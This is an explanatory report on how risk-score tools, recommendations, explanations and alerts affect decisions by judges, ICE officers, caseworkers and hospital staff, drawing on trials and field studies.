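*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave one judge the printout in even-numbered cases and withheld it in odd-numbered ones. The judge released people on a signed promise to return, rather than cash bail, in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 with it. Rates of missed court dates and new crimes hardly differed either.

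The judge did take the printout into account, though. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a second analysis of the trial, found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The number of people released stayed the same, so the printout seems to have made the judge more lenient with some defendants and harsher with others. It did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation every time would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would not have got into trouble.

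When the judge and the recommendation disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher. Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless the county considers a new crime or a missed court date serious enough relative to an overly harsh decision.

*Triage Score* describes a later trial in Utah that found a larger shift. It covered 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges were much stricter than the tool. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges who could see the recommendation made the same decision in about 28% of cases, compared with about 20% for judges who could not. The shift may have been larger because Utah's judges decided from files on a screen, without a hearing or arguments from lawyers, while Dane County's judge heard from lawyers on both sides and so had more to weigh against a printout. But the advice also differed,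 mostly favouring leniency in Utah and severity in Dane County.

Neither trial can show what the recommendation did on its own, because judges got it in the same document as the scores.

### Judges who disagreed with the policy

Virginia introduced a sentencing risk tool in 2003 to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison. For each eligible offender, it recommended for or against diversion, a sentence other than prison. The researchers Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations. Judges overrode 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it, according to a comparison in Hausman (2025), *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*.

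Many of these overrides were disagreements about values rather than forecasts. Lee and colleagues note in their summary of the Virginia study that young offenders tend to have high risk scores, but judges were often lenient with them. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth makes the crime less blameworthy. If a tool measures only risk, youth counts against the offender.

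Judges were also more lenient than the tool with offenders who had jobs or were married, and harsher with Black offenders, which may reflect bias. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges used the tool less as the years passed. It did not produce the expected gains in public safety.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation for diversion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have behaved like people with the same score whom judges released. If judges had good reasons for some of the prison sentences, reoffending would have risen more than in the simulation.

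### Kentucky added advice to a score

Kentucky's bail decisions allow a cleaner test because judges already had risk scores when the state introduced recommendations. In June 2011, the state began recommending lenient bail terms for defendants whose risk was below a cut-off. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares cases that received this advice with cases that did not. It finds that the lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

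Kentucky's score ran from 0 to 24 at the time. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, lists 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. As with Wisconsin's dropout labels, risk can't easily explain a sharp difference in treatment between people just above and just below a cutoff.

An effect of this size in marginal cases is compatible with a small effect overall. After Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, according to an analysis published by the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation. It would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the recommendations. Lee and colleagues, citing Albright's earlier work, also report that judges departed from the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

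An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* suggests that advice matters even when the judge already knows the risk, because it gives the judge "reputational cover". The public can see the judge's mistake when a released defendant commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who released the defendant on the state's advice can share the blame for the visible mistake, and so has less reason to avoid it.

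### How blame moves the cut-off

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add this kind of pressure to the cut-off formula. In their model, an official who goes against the tool and turns out to be wrong suffers an extra personal penalty. This may be an audit or a reprimand. It may also be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People measure both from a reference point, and McLaughlin and Spiess argue that the recommended action becomes that point.

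At the agency where a missed case is 5 times as bad as a needless investigation, the cut-off for investigating is a risk of 1/6. If the tool recommends investigating, a caseworker who closes the case and is wrong will have to explain the decision. If the caseworker dreads this as much as the missed case itself, a missed case becomes 10 times as bad for them as a needless investigation, and their own cut-off falls to 1/11. A caseworker who has taken the recommendation into account and still puts the risk at 14% will then investigate, even though that risk is below the agency's cut-off.

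Cover has the opposite effect. Suppose the tool recommends closing the case, and this reduces the penalty the caseworker expects for a missed case from 5 to 3. The caseworker's cut-off then rises from 1/6 to 1/4, so they will close a case with a 20% risk, which the agency would want investigated. Cover improves decisions if fear of blame had made officials stricter than the agency would want, and makes them worse if officials were already about right.

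Replacing "Investigate" with a number may not remove the pressure. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor can read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, describes judges who use risk scores to manage their own legitimacy, so a score without a recommendation can also protect or expose the person who reads it. Frontline managers have some control over this pressure. If a supervisor asks for an explanation only when staff depart from the tool, staff learn that agreeing with it is safer.

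### The tool that stopped recommending release

The clearest case of a policy change made through a recommendation comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Since 2013, ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people while it tries to deport them. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how it worked. The software used database records and interview answers to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. It then gave one of four outputs: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, release, or refer the case to a supervisor. An officer agreed or gave reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor made the final decision.

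ICE removed the bond option in February 2015 and the release option in June 2017. After that, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case, even for a person with the lowest ratings. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* quotes an official statement that the second change was meant to align ICE's processes with an executive order on immigration enforcement. An ICE spokesman said staff could still override the tool, according to a court filing in Justia's *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

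In practice they rarely did. Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after the change on 5 June 2017 and found that releases, including those on bond, fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. ICE also changed how the tool scored the risk of absconding and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so Hausman's estimate reflects the combined effect of all these changes. After them, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

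Before the change, officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never those to detain. Afterwards they disagreed with "detain" slightly more often. Supervisors responded by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release, so the supervisors' review, which might have been a check on the software, made its new setting harder to resist.

The court filing also cites a news report that the number of people without a criminal record whom ICE detained tripled in 2017, to more than 43,000. The software cannot account for all of the increase, because the government was also arresting more low-risk people. In New York, officers had begun to reject the tool's advice in February 2017, four months before the change, and Koulish and Evans argue that the officers' dissent led to the change. The new recommendation seems to have spread and reinforced a practice that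 had already begun.

That practice was also hard to undo. In March 2020 a federal judge ordered ICE's New York office to stop following its no-release policy and return to individual assessments (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Velesaca v. Decker*). The parties settled in 2022. In March 2025 the detainees' lawyers alleged that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8% (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Reported*, 2025). The lawyers say in The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that a court later ordered ICE to comply.

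By September 2026 the dispute had shifted from the software to the law. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the administration's "mandatory detention" policy and that the Supreme Court was likely to have the final say. Where the law makes detention mandatory, a risk tool has no individual decision to support.

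### When is a recommendation worth having?

Supporters of recommendations want similar cases to be treated alike. In one large study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. A recommendation holds every case to one standard, but it makes the final decisions consistent only if officials follow it evenly, and the judges in Kentucky and Virginia did not.

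Recommendations should also save time, which matters to a team leader with forty flagged cases. But they do so only in cases where officials can take the advice without checking it. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, argue that in medicine these tend to be the straightforward cases, where experts need little help. In complex cases, weighing the tool's advice becomes an additional task.

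Critics object that recommendations hide policy choices, and ICE's software is a good example. Bare scores hide them too, because each official applies a private cut-off that nobody else can inspect. Recommendations that follow a written table, like those that accompany the PSA, can be open to public argument, but only if the agency publishes the table, the reasons for it and every change. A screen could also print the cut-off beside the advice, as in "14% risk; we investigate above 9%", so that caseworkers who disagree can tell whether they disagree with the forecast or the policy.

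Evidence from courts is a poor guide to whether agency staff will resist a bad recommendation, because judges are independent and most readers of public-sector screens are not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign of over-reliance. ICE officers answer to supervisors, as caseworkers and benefit staff do, and Hausman thinks this may be why they almost never overrode advice to detain.

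It is harder to design an interface that protects officials from blame for departing from the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess propose giving a recommendation less often if officials see a downside to rejecting it, and adding a "don't know" output for borderline cases. Officials can still infer from "don't know" that the risk is near the cut-off, and they remain free to use what they know about the case. If officials treat the score itself as advice, the tool could withhold it in borderline cases. These proposals come from a mathematical model, and in practice officials may guess at a missing score, as teams in Douglas County sometimes did.

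An online experiment offers some support for more selective advice. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), participants played a hiring game in which only the algorithm had the applicant's personality type and only the participant knew the role. Participants who received recommendations designed to add to what they already knew made better decisions than those who received recommendations based on the algorithm's best prediction. They also did better than either people or the algorithm alone. However, participants did not have to answer to a supervisor for hiring the wrong person.

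A screen can also show what is likely to happen under each available action and leave the choice open. Sivaraman and colleagues built a prototype for intensive care in which a doctor selects a treatment plan for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and sees the predicted risk of needing a further drug under that plan. A child protection version might show "14% if you close the case, 9% if you investigate". Officials could then compare the actions, which a single risk figure doesn't allow, and decide for themselves how much weight to give the difference.

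The second number is difficult to produce because few agencies have measured what their investigations achieve. Even when it is available, officials may not use it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot study in which randomly chosen employment caseworkers could see which programme would probably help each jobseeker most. The advice was based on estimated effects instead of risk, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

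## Do explanations help officials use a score well?

A caseworker who sees a score of 15 may want to know why it isn't 5. Designers try to answer with an explanation, such as a list of the facts that raised the score. Agencies want explanations to help staff catch the tool's errors, to justify decisions to the people affected, and to persuade staff to accept the tool. These aims can conflict, because an explanation that makes a wrong score sound convincing may lead staff to accept the tool more readily and catch fewer of its errors.

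### Four explanations of one score

Suppose a neighbour tells a hotline that the parents of a two-year-old often leave her alone in the evening. The tool estimates a 14% risk that the county will remove her from home within two years, and displays a score of 15. The main kinds of explanation might look like this:

| Kind of explanation | What the official sees |
|---|---|
| List of contributing factors | "Average risk 4%. Four earlier reports: +7 points. Child aged two: +3 points. This child: 14%." |
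| Similar past cases | "Of the 50 past cases most like this one, 7 ended in removal." |
| Counterfactual | "The score would be 9 if the family had one earlier report instead of four." |
| General account of the model | "The model uses county records and ignores the new report. The county removes about 14% of children who score 15." |

A list of contributing factors divides the prediction among the pieces of information the model used. SHAP, a common method, uses a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. In the invented case, the calculation starts from the average risk of 4%. Adding the four earlier reports raises the risk to 10%, and then adding the child's age raises it to 14%, so the reports contribute 6 points and age contributes 4. If age is added first, it raises the risk to 6% and the reports then raise it to 14%, so the reports contribute 8 points and age contributes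 2. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 7 points for the reports and 3 for age.

The software finds similar past cases by searching for the records closest to the new one. The results depend on how the designers define closeness, since two families with four earlier reports each may have little else in common.

A counterfactual describes a small change to the inputs that would change the model's output, so it is a fact about the model, not the family. For example, deleting three old reports from the county's database would lower the score without making the child any safer.

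A general explanation of a model is the same for every case. It describes the data the model uses, how often its predictions are right, and what the model leaves out.

### What hotline staff in Allegheny County wanted

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline. The county had used its screening tool for about five years, but many staff still saw it as a missed opportunity. How much they relied on the score depended partly on whether they had information about the family that the model lacked, and partly on what they believed the model could do. Staff had received little training on how the tool worked, and some had improvised their own tests of it.

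On the same visits, the researchers showed ideas for a better screen, mostly as sketches, to 12 of the staff. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports the staff's reactions.

| Idea | Staff who thought it would help |
|---|---|
| Let staff add or remove the information behind the score | 8 of 8 |
| Point out factors the worker may have missed | 6 of 7 |
| List what the tool counted beside what it could not count | 6 of 8 |
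| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 |

The most popular idea began as a way to explain the score, but staff wanted to use it to correct the score. The tool made them include relatives who had died or who played no part in the child's life. One supervisor described a father who went to jail ten years ago and has since turned his life around, and wanted the score to reflect both facts. Common explanation methods can't make these corrections because they only divide the score among the information the model has already used.

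A factor list can also be accurate and still mislead. One screener, told that a sketch showed a mother's fourth report, wanted to know what was in the reports, because feuding neighbours sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the score. "Four earlier reports" would correctly explain a high score for such a family, but it would not show that the reports came from a quarrel. Staff therefore wanted to open the records behind each factor as well as see its weight.

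They also thought a list of what the tool leaves out would be useful. One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who had a low score because another county had provided the child's services. Hotline staff investigated anyway. A note on the screen that the tool has no records from other counties might help a less experienced screener do the same.

Staff disagreed about the value of seeing similar past cases. Some thought it would make decisions more consistent or help to back up a recommendation. Others thought the comparison was wrong in principle or would entrench old biases. One supervisor said, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Her objection also applies to the score, since any statistical prediction about a family is based on what happened to other families.

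If screeners can change the inputs, they can remove an inconvenient fact to get whatever score they want, and the tool no longer provides a second opinion. The staff anticipated this and suggested that supervisors should see both the original and the adjusted score, with a written reason for the change. Kawakami and colleagues leave open whether that would be enough. They didn't build working versions of the ideas or measure their effect on decisions, so the results show what experienced staff wanted, but not whether it would help them.

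### Sibyl, a screen built with call screeners

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) built an explanation screen with 19 social workers and supervisors from Larimer County, Colorado. The researchers included the tool developer Rhema Vaithianathan. The model behind Sibyl used 461 factors to produce a 1-to-20 score for the risk of removal.

The researchers first watched teams handle reports without the score, then asked three teams to decide real past cases with it. The teams tended to ignore the score when it disagreed with them, and were unsure what it measured. "Wish we knew how we got to the score," said one. The researchers then designed five pages for them:

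- "Case-Specific Details" listed the factors behind the child's score, calculated with SHAP.
- "Sandbox" let staff change up to four factors and see the new score.
- "Similar Cases" showed timelines of past cases with similar records.
- "Factor Importance" ranked the factors that mattered most to the model in general.
- "Factor Distributions" described past children with a given score and how many of them the county had removed.

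The screeners rejected the Similar Cases page before the main test because their training discourages them from deciding one case by its resemblance to another. Thirteen screeners then used the other four pages on up to seven cases each. The cases combined artificial records with real reports in which the names had been changed. The screeners rated the factor list as helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews, the page on past children in 20.5% and the sandbox in 16.4%. They never chose the general ranking. Twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience preferred the factor list about as strongly.

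This result is strong evidence of what screeners like to read. The factor list resembled their existing routine of weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors". The researchers adopted those terms and put the two lists side by side. The factor list was also the default page, and screeners had only a few minutes for each case, so its lead may come partly from being what they saw first.

The researchers made several changes to make the list readable. The first version showed more than 400 factors, many with almost no effect, so they cut the default to ten. The first version also listed a child's age both as a number and as yes-or-no categories, which could seem to contradict each other. It marked parents' missing dates of birth as a sign of lower risk, and one participant couldn't imagine how that would protect a child. The list described the model accurately, but staff wanted information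 about the family.

That odd factor might have prompted an analyst to check the model, but Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners used explanations to correct its errors. When screeners thought a score was wrong, they usually dismissed it altogether. Their most common reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with what they already thought.

The evaluation measured screeners' own reports of helpfulness, trust and confidence. It could not measure whether they made better decisions, because the artificial records had no real outcomes. The Colorado hospital trial doesn't show this either, because it did not test a display of risk factors.

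### Judges and "what if"

Counterfactuals are popular with researchers because people often explain events by saying what would have happened otherwise. To generate one, the software looks for the altered record that is closest to the real one and makes the model give a chosen different output. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested counterfactuals with eight American judges who already used the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that gives judges scores and a recommendation on release.

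Each judge worked through invented cases while thinking aloud, completing about four in an hour. The judge read the defendant's record and the tool's recommendation, and decided what to do. The screen then listed single changes to the record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, such as one missed court date instead of two, and the judge could keep or revise the decision.

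At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes in the counterfactuals for facts. One asked whether a single missed court date was now the defendant's record. Others didn't understand how the same person's record could be both better and worse than before. When a counterfactual added a pending charge, they wanted to know what the charge was. In a real court, a judge who made this mistake could jail someone because of a conviction that never happened.

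Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored the changes and went back to their original decisions. The researchers suspected their instructions had caused this, so they gave the last four judges a live presentation with examples of how to use the information. Nearly all of these judges could explain what a counterfactual was, but they still didn't use the counterfactuals.

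Yacoby and colleagues think legal training is the reason. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not whether the case would have come out differently if the defendant had had a different past. The judges' position was also reasonable given their job, which was to decide about the person in front of them, while the counterfactuals were about the software. They also saw the explanation only after making up their minds, so it had less chance to affect the decision.

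One of the eight judges did see a use for the list. If changing a single fact moved the recommendation several steps, this judge would ask what was wrong with the tool. The judge might also use the list to decide what to ask about at a hearing, such as why the defendant had missed court two years earlier. Both uses would help catch errors. Eight judges are too few to show how common this view is, but designers can't count on it, since the other seven didn't share it.

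### What employment caseworkers could not see

In the Danish municipality of Lyngby-Taarbæk, caseworkers saw plenty of information about a score but no explanation of how that information fitted together. From December 2020, the job centre tested ASTA, a tool that rates newly unemployed people's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high, which staff called green, yellow and red. For *Er du grøn?* ("Are you green?"), Flügge, Møller and colleagues (2022) interviewed four caseworkers there 16 times and observed them at work.

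Each colour came with a list of 50 questions and answers about the person. The list did not show which answers had raised or lowered the risk, or by how much. Staff and managers also didn't know how often the colours were right. Some entries puzzled the caseworkers, such as the longitude of the person's home, and others seemed irrelevant, such as whether the person lived in a flat. One caseworker said it was impossible to get an overview of the list, and another said there was no time to read it. The caseworkers looked at the colour and relied on their own judgement.

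The caseworkers could not explain why the tool rated an older woman with arthritis and dyslexia green and a carpenter who had been out of work for two months yellow. There may have been a good reason, but they had no way to find it. Yet one entry even in this poor list pointed to a real fault. It recorded how often people had updated their job-search log, and the tool made its assessments in the first four weeks of unemployment. Several caseworkers objected that people often didn't learn about the log until a couple of weeks in, so the tool was scoring them on a task they hadn't been told to do.

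The developer, Schultz, told the researchers in January 2022 that a newer version with fewer variables could show which facts had influenced each person's rating. That would answer one of the caseworkers' complaints, but they would still need to know how accurate the ratings were.

Sweden's public employment service gave its caseworkers a more selective explanation. From 2020 it used a tool to help decide who could join Prepare and Match, a programme in which private or other providers coach jobseekers. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of how the agency explained these decisions, the tool used a neural network, whose calculations are hard for people to follow, to estimate each person's chance of finding work within six months. It combined this estimate with how long the person had been unemployed and put them in one of three groups: too near to the job market for the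 programme, suitable for it, or too far away.

Caseworkers saw the recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. Jobseekers got a letter that named a few, such as length of unemployment, city and working hours. The letter didn't give the factors' values or say whether each had counted for or against them. Caseworkers received similar information, and some said they couldn't tell what had decided the outcome when the answer was no.

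The ranking of factors was doubtful. The template always put length of unemployment first, even for people whose result depended more on other factors. The software ranked the other factors with LIME, which builds a simple model to imitate the neural network on similar cases. LIME then measures how much each factor affects the simple model's output. It can produce different explanations for the same prediction.

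The list could even mislead the reader about the direction of a factor's effect. Suppose the tool rates a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks as too near to the job market to need the programme. Age may have considerably lowered the estimated chance of a job, and so would appear on the list. The reader would conclude that being 50 had contributed to the "too near" rating, when it had made that rating less likely.

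The most important omission was the thresholds between the three groups, which the agency adjusted from time to time, partly to keep enrolment within its budget. The agency could therefore refuse a jobseeker because it had moved a threshold, but send them a letter about their own circumstances instead.

### Do explanations make decisions more accurate?

The broadest recent evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many experiments on explainable AI (XAI). On average, people given AI advice with an explanation did better than people given no help, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone. The kind of explanation made no significant difference by itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so even the small average gain from explanations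 may be an overestimate.

In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2024) called earlier research inconsistent. Some of the disagreement may come from studies making different comparisons. Suppose people get 65% of cases right alone, 74% with a score, and 75% with a score and an explanation. A study that compares people working alone with people who have both finds a gain of 10 percentage points, but 9 of those come from the score. For an agency that already shows a score, the relevant figure is the 1 point gained by adding an explanation.

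Explanations can also change how people rely on advice without changing how often people make the right decision. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports an experiment with several explanation screens. Participants who found the explanations useful or trusted the system more were less likely to reject good advice but also more likely to accept bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out.

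Suppose an explanation persuades the hypothetical official who made 82 right decisions in 100 cases to follow all 80 of the tool's right recommendations and 18 of its 20 wrong ones. Under-reliance falls from 5% to zero, and over-reliance rises from 70% to 90%. The official still makes 82 right decisions, although agreement with the tool rises from 90% to 98%.

An explanation can increase trust in a wrong score because the reasons given for it usually look as sensible as those for a right one. Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and others in which trust rose even though the explanation did not accurately describe the algorithm. Explanations did not affect trust among the Dutch police officers surveyed by Selten and colleagues, so the increase is not inevitable.

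Explanations seem to help more when the reader can check them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support and found that explanations written by a language model worked best for logical reasoning in words, though no kind of support was best for every task. A reader can follow a logical argument and spot the step that fails. A hotline screener can check whether a family had four earlier reports, but can't check whether four reports should add 7 points to the risk score.

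Participants in most of these experiments also never find out whether they were right, so the results are weak evidence about what staff might learn from explanations over several years.

### Matching the explanation to its purpose

| Explanation | Catching errors | Justifying a decision to the citizen | Winning staff acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing factors | Useful if staff can see the values and check them against the records | Useful only if it gives the values, their direction and the threshold | The screeners' clear favourite |
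| Similar past cases | Better for reviewing odd scores later than for deciding a case | Weak, because the person can't answer for other people's cases | Divides staff |
| Counterfactual | Can reveal a tool that is too sensitive to one fact | Useful when it shows what would have led to a different result | The judges ignored it |
| General account | Warns staff about what the tool can't see | Describes the process but not the person's own case | Better suited to training than to live decisions |

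These conclusions about citizens rest mostly on arguments about what a person needs for an appeal, since none of the experiments tested whether explanations helped anyone win one. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* gives a good model of an explanation from another Swedish agency, which cut a person's sickness benefit. In its letter, the agency told the person that they had worked 24 hours a week for more than three months, and that this showed an improved ability to work. The person could dispute either the hours or the conclusion, which someone told only that "working time" had contributed could not do.

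For the employment service, the same study suggests a letter that rates the person's need for support at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 and explains that the programme is for people between 3 and 7. The letter would leave out the list of factors because their rankings are unreliable. Counterfactuals are harder to put in a letter. "You would qualify if you had a degree" might be practical advice for one jobseeker but useless to another, so the study proposes letting people ask their own what-if questions.

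Explaining the score also does not always explain the decision. If a team investigates a family because a child has a new injury, and the score ignores new reports, telling the parents the factors behind the score would give them the wrong reason. The official has to supply the right one. Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits (2023), in *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector*, use the ASTA interviews to argue that giving the right reason becomes harder when a tool puts its output ahead of its reasoning.

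Officials sometimes also have to justify a decision to their supervisor. A supervisor in Allegheny said that a factor list could help staff defend an override, because they could point to a factor that had raised the score but didn't matter in that case.

Some explanations may also be more useful to frontline managers than to the staff who make the first decision. The Larimer County screeners thought the sandbox could help supervisors review scores and decisions afterwards, and county officials wanted to use similar cases to investigate unusual scores. The teams had five to ten minutes for each report, but a supervisor who has an hour for one puzzling case can open the old files and check whether the families were really alike.

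## When do alerts help, and when are they ignored?

Alerts appear without officials having to open them, unlike scores and explanations. Each alert takes some of their attention, even if the case doesn't need it. Staff who get used to alerts may also take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Five choices behind an alert

A housing department might use a tool that warns it when a tenant is likely to lose their home. The tool's designer has at least five choices to make.

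| Choice | Less demanding alert | More demanding alert |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Appears only at very high risk | Appears at moderate risk too |
| Recipient | The tenant's housing officer | The officer, the team leader and the duty desk |
| Interruption | An icon beside the tenant's name | A box that blocks the screen |
| Response | None | The officer must acknowledge it or record an action |
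| Withdrawal | Disappears when the tenant clears the arrears | Stays until a team leader closes it |

Most research on alert design comes from hospitals. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, distinguish interruptive alerts, which break into a doctor's work, from passive ones, such as icons, which the doctor has to notice. People tend to overlook passive alerts and dismiss interruptive ones.

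Sending an alert to several people protects against one of them missing it, but each may assume that another will act. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, a plan for a trial on 45 wards, describes a sepsis alert that goes to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a doctor must both acknowledge it. This makes two people responsible for responding, although acknowledging the alert doesn't prove that either examined the patient.

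An alert can also be correct about the record but appear when it isn't useful. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. Pharmacists do part of this check, and the alert appears if a doctor opens the task before they finish. Another alert, meant to identify patients at risk of suicide, appears if a patient's problem list includes any diagnosis of depression, even if the patient came in for something else.

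### What a threshold costs in staff time

Two measures describe how well an alert separates cases with a problem from cases without it. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of problem cases that set off an alert. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that don't. Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases and a base rate of 2%, so 200 cases have the problem and 9,800 do not. The table compares two thresholds for the same tool.

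| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Correct alerts | 0.80 × 200 = 160 | 0.50 × 200 = 100 |
| False alarms | 0.10 × 9,800 = 980 | 0.02 × 9,800 = 196 |
| All alerts | 1,140 | 296 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14% | 34% |
| Missed cases | 40 | 100 |
| Review time at five minutes each | 95 hours | About 25 hours |

Even with a specificity of 90%, the tool raises six false alarms for every correct alert at the lower threshold, because so few cases have the problem. Only about 14% of its alerts are correct. If 20% of cases had the problem, the same tool would raise 1,600 correct alerts and 800 false ones, so 67% would be correct. The 14% figure is realistic for rare problems and close to the share of correct flags from DWP's urgent-message model.

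The lower threshold finds 60 more cases than the higher one but produces 844 more alerts. For each extra case, staff therefore handle about 14 more alerts, which takes about 70 minutes. Few people would object to that extra work if the alert concerned a child in danger, but a benefits office looking for small overpayments might lose money on it. The people flagged in the 784 additional false alarms may also face delays or questions.

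This assumes that staff read every alert with equal care. If they act on only half of the 160 correct alerts at the lower threshold, they catch 80 cases, fewer than the 100 they would catch by reading every alert at the higher one. Staff catch more cases at the lower threshold only if they act on more than 62.5% of its correct alerts. To choose a threshold, an agency therefore needs to know both how accurate the model is and what its staff do when the number of alerts rises.

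### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people receive too many alerts, especially irrelevant ones. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large American health system whose inpatient software produced 53,106 interruptive alerts a month. The alerts took up about 71 hours of staff time in total, or roughly five seconds each. Staff can recognise a familiar message in that time, but they can hardly check it against a patient's record.

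Clinicians in many hospitals dismiss most alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* summarises research in which clinicians across different health systems overrode 49% to 96% of warnings about harmful drug interactions. But *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a study of 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia, found that doctors overrode only 22% in the emergency department and 26% to 29% elsewhere. Those alerts covered a wider range of problems, including doses above the maximum, which may be easier to confirm and correct than a possible interaction.

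Newton and colleagues asked 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites what alert fatigue was like. Some no longer noticed alerts at all. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest, or assumed it was irrelevant because earlier alerts of that kind had been. Some doctors became more careful after making a mistake, but the old habit tended to return.

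Reading and interpreting each alert is tiring, so doctors who took alerts seriously could also become fatigued. Several problems had little to do with the number of alerts. Doctors dismissed reminders that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. Some had never learned what response an alert called for, so they picked whichever option seemed to make sense. We can't tell from twenty volunteers how common these problems are, but their accounts suggest different remedies. A designer might make an overlooked icon more prominent, but a badly timed reminder needs to appear at a different time.

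In UK public hospitals, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10, according to a study cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and busier shifts, which could explain part of the difference.

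A high override rate does not prove that staff are tired or careless. At the lower threshold in the table, an official who judged every alert perfectly would dismiss 980 of 1,140, or 86%, and one who dismissed most alerts without reading them could have the same rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, therefore advises managers to look at several measures together, including how many alerts each role receives, how many call for action, how quickly staff respond and what happens to patients afterwards. Checking a random sample of dismissed alerts would also let managers estimate how many of those alerts were right.

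### What redesign achieved

Hospitals have cut the number of alerts substantially. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre where a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were found on later review to be clinically insignificant. After the hospital withdrew the system and introduced more selective criteria, alerts fell by 75% and staff accepted more of those that remained. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* reports that interruptive warnings about drug interactions fell by 40% at a children's hospital in Tennessee after it suppressed some warnings and used patient information to filter others.

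These figures don't show whether patients became safer. Raising the threshold from the lower value in the table to the higher one also removes about three-quarters of all alerts, but the agency then misses 60 more cases. Staff would probably accept a larger share of the remaining alerts, because a larger share would be correct, so the missed cases wouldn't show up in the acceptance rate.

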